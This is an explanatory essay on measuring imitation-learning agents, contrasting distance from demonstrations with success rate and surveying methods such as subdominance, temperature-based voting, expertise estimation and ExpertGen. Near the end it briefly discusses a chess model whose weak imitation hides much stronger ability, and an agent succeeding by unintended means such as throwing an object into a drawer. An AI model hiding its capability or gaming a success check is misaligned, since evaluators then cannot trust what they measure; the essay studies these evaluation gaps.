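A metric based on distance to the demonstrations counts it as an error when a learned policy drops either a demonstrator's style or a demonstrator's mistakes, although a user may have wanted the style and usually did not want the mistakes.

Suppose that 70% of a pool of demonstrations succeed and 30% fail. An agent that copies the pool faithfully repeats the failures in the same proportion. The distances below are total variation between distributions of whole runs:

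| Agent | Success rate | Distance from the pool | Distance from the successful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 70% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Copies only the successes | 100% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fails twice as often as the pool | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds in a way nobody demonstrated | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The second and third agents are equally far from the pool, although one always succeeds and the other usually fails. The success rate distinguishes these two, but not the second agent from the fourth. An evaluator who knows which demonstrations succeeded can compare agents with only the successful ones, as in the last column.

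Without such labels, an evaluator may still know which quantities should be low. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, point out that matching the demonstrators' average on each cost only guarantees their average performance. They use a measure called subdominance, which compares an agent's run with a demonstration on every cost feature $f_k$:

$$\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,[f_k(\text{agent})-f_k(\text{demonstration})]+1\big).$$

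The agent must beat the demonstration by a margin of $1/\alpha_k$ on each feature to score 0. Suppose a person lands a simulated spacecraft 3 metres from the pad while it rotates at 4 degrees per second, and the margins are 1 metre and 1 degree per second. An agent that lands 1 metre away at 2 degrees per second scores 0, while an exact copy of the person scores 2. A score of 0 guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the person under any non-negative weighting of these costs. The guarantee doesn't cover costs that the evaluator left out.

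### Agents copy slowness as well as failure

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained policies by behavioural cloning on Mandlekar and colleagues' human recordings of the nut-fitting task. They compared policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the two operators labelled "better" with policies trained on 100 from the two labelled "worse". Within the usual limit of 25 seconds, the "better" group's policies succeeded 55% of the time and the "worse" group's 35%. With 100 seconds, the success rates were 57% and 52%.

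Slowness therefore accounted for most of the gap. In runs with a single grasp, the policies trained on the worse pair took 1.95 times as long to get from grasp to success, and the operators had taken 1.74 times as long. On the drink-can task, extra time closed much less of the gap. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting success at several time limits, or successes per unit of execution time. On the nut task with a 100-second limit, the policies trained on the worse pair still had 26% fewer successes per unit of execution time.

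Training on a mix of demonstrations from both groups can give worse results than training on either group's alone. When each pair of operators supplied half of the 100 demonstrations, the success rate within 100 seconds was 47%, 5 percentage points lower than with the worse pair alone. Unequal skill probably isn't the only cause, because pooling demonstrations from the two better operators also gave worse results than using the same number from one of them. Their different styles may have conflicted.

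### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation isn't generally intended to produce an agent better than its expert. Developers can get one by training many copies and choosing the one with the highest return, but they need the reward to do this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a way that doesn't need the reward. They trained networks to predict the next move, using only online chess games between players rated below a cap. The training data contained moves and results but no ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of known strength.

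The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The improvement depended on a low temperature, a setting that sharpens a policy's probabilities before it picks an action:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}.$$

At temperature $\tau=1$, the policy plays moves in the proportions it learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator can't beat its best teacher at this temperature if every teacher contributes equally in every position, because its expected reward is the teachers' average. Near $\tau=0$, the imitator always plays the move the teachers choose most often. It then beats the best teacher if these moves earn more, on average, than that teacher's play.

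For example, suppose that players find the best move in a position 40% of the time. The table shows how often the imitator finds it:

| The players' other moves | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different mistakes, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One common mistake, 50%, and another, 10% | 40% | 38% | 0% |

Voting removes scattered mistakes, but when the most common move is a mistake, the imitator always makes it. Near temperature 0, the imitator's total variation distance from the players is 0.6 when mistakes are scattered and 0.5 when the most common move is a mistake, so the imitator that always blunders matches its players more closely.

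In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose largely through occasional blunders, which a vote can remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network didn't improve on its teachers because the teachers' mistakes were less varied. Moves did vary least in the data capped at 1500, but this is weak support because it comes from only three datasets and from positions that recur often, mainly openings and endgames. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

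Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each of the 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The experiment confirms that voting works when errors are independent, but the researchers built in that independence, and real people often share misconceptions.

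Even when experts share misconceptions, a model trained on their writing can outperform them if they write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and was more likely to write about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Abreu and colleagues call this selection, because people who know a topic are overrepresented in the training data about it. In a third route, generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. This was harder. The model reached 34% accuracy, against 20% for a simple shortcut, though writing out the intermediate step raised accuracy above 60%.

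### Estimating who is skilled

The simplest response to unequal skill is to discard the weakest demonstrators. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that this can significantly improve a policy. But it also leaves less data. The table gives success rates on the nut task, where each pair of operators supplied 100 recordings:

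| Operators | Cloning with memory | Expertise estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Here, cloning did best with everyone's recordings. The last column comes from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, whose method keeps all the data but gives less weight to people it estimates to be less skilled. It needs to know who made each recording, but not how good they are. For a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows a shared best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise acts at random:

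$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

With four possible actions and $\rho_i=0.6$, a demonstrator takes the right action 70% of the time. The method fits $\pi^*$ and every $\rho_i$ together. It can also let $\rho_i$ depend on the state, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

The assumption can make varied behaviour look like incompetence. If someone goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, that mix might be the best policy, or left might always be the correct choice and the person might choose at random 60% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can resolve this ambiguity under certain conditions, but only if it is given the skills each state requires.

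The nut results don't clearly show that estimating skill caused the gains. The method gained about 7 or 8 percentage points when both operators had the same label, 3 or 4 when the data combined two labels, and nothing with all six people. If the benefit came from discounting weak demonstrators, one would expect larger gains from the more mixed groups. However, the larger pools also had more data, and each result averages only three training runs. Chess endgames provide better evidence that the estimates track skill, because estimated expertise rose with the players' ratings, although the top two groups were almost tied.

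The method beat its best demonstrator in a simulated test with three tasks in a row. Each demonstrator was expert at one task. In the most extreme case, they chose correctly only 1% of the time on the other two and otherwise acted randomly. The learned policy then averaged a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators chose correctly half the time on their weaker tasks, the policy did slightly worse than the best demonstrator, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.90.

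That test created unequal skill by adding random actions to trained policies. *VILD* (Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2019), which estimates expertise while inferring a reward, also used artificial demonstrators. All ten were the same policy, trained by reinforcement learning, with different amounts of noise added to its actions. On Walker2d, *VILD* earned a return of 3,470, compared with 1,410 for GAIL. It ranked the demonstrators accurately, though its noise estimates were less accurate for the weakest. *VILD* assumes Gaussian noise, which this test used, but it also did well when the noise varied over time, earning 3,115 compared with 834 for GAIL.

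The Alignment Newsletter points out that *VILD* wasn't tested on human demonstrations. Noise centred on a good policy's actions scatters errors around the right answer, and such errors are the easiest kind for these methods to remove. The slower operators in Guo and colleagues' study weren't simply noisy versions of the faster ones. Researchers still use noise to simulate low skill. *AWLS* (2026) made low-quality demonstrations by adding noise until a trained expert's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%. The noise persisted over several steps, which is more realistic than independent errors, but it doesn't test whether a method can handle a misconception that several people share.

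*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends Beliaev and colleagues' approach so that it infers rewards. An evaluator could give any of these methods a harder test by having most of the synthetic demonstrators make the same systematic mistake.

### Two measures for two questions

*ExpertGen* shows how to report improvement and closeness together. It clones a policy from scripted demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to raise its success rate. The cloned policy is a diffusion model, like several of the kitchen agents. *ExpertGen* leaves this model unchanged and learns only which starting noise to feed it, so the new actions should stay close to familiar ones. Residual reinforcement learning, by contrast, adds small corrections to the original actions.

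The paper reports the success rate and, separately, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the new policy's actions and the original policy's in the same states. This version of the distance squares each movement, averages the squares, and takes the square root.

| Task | Original success | Residual success | Residual distance | ExpertGen success | ExpertGen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 69.8% | 84.3% | 0.23 | 99.8% | 0.08 |
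| Lift a brick | 72.6% | 98.4% | 0.22 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| Push a pear | 50.5% | 56.5% | 0.23 | 83.3% | 0.14 |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.24 | 80.7% | 0.39 |

On the brick task, the methods succeed almost equally often, but *ExpertGen* changes the original behaviour less. On the drawer task, *ExpertGen* changes it more and succeeds far more often. Ranking the methods only by distance from the original behaviour would favour a policy that almost never puts the object away. The original policy also failed at the drawer task, so there was little reason to stay close to it.

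Like held-out error, this distance is measured only on states from the demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs, so a small distance doesn't mean the robot moves like a person.

### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what the agent is for:

| Purpose | Leading measure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling people | Distance from held-out behaviour at the same skill level | Success rate, which should match theirs |
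| Completing a task | Success rate or return | Distance from successful demonstrations |
| Improving a policy without leaving familiar behaviour | Success rate, among agents that pass the check | A limit on unfamiliar states and actions, set in advance |

When the aim is to model people, playing better than they do is an error. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives its model the players' ratings and scores it by how often it predicts their actual moves, which it does 57.1% of the time. The paper measures playing strength separately, with a different model. Prediction accuracy isn't enough to evaluate a simulation of players, though. In the example above with six scattered mistakes, a model that always picks the best move is right 40% of the time, while a perfect simulation, which draws moves in the players' proportions, matches the next player's move only 22% of the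 time. An evaluator should therefore compare the simulated players' distribution of moves with the real players' distribution.

A model that faithfully imitates weak players can also be capable of playing much better than they do. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a chess model on positions selected because the model blundered at its lowest skill setting but found the best move at higher ones. When set to imitate players rated below 1200, the model chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Retraining only its output layer raised the figure to 82.8%. A close match to beginners is therefore good evidence of how the model plays at that setting, but not of how well it can play.

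If the distance is large, the evaluator should watch the most unusual runs, in case the agent succeeds in a way the success rate doesn't penalise, such as by throwing the object into the drawer. The distance itself shouldn't lower the agent's score when the aim is to complete a task.

An ordinary distance from the whole pool is a poor limit for the third purpose because it penalises an agent for not copying the failed runs. Density is more suitable, since an agent that copies only the successful runs stays in states the demonstrators visited. Low coverage is acceptable if the agent is leaving out mistakes. The evaluator should also compare actions, as *ExpertGen* does, because an agent can reach a state the demonstrators visited and then do something they never did there.
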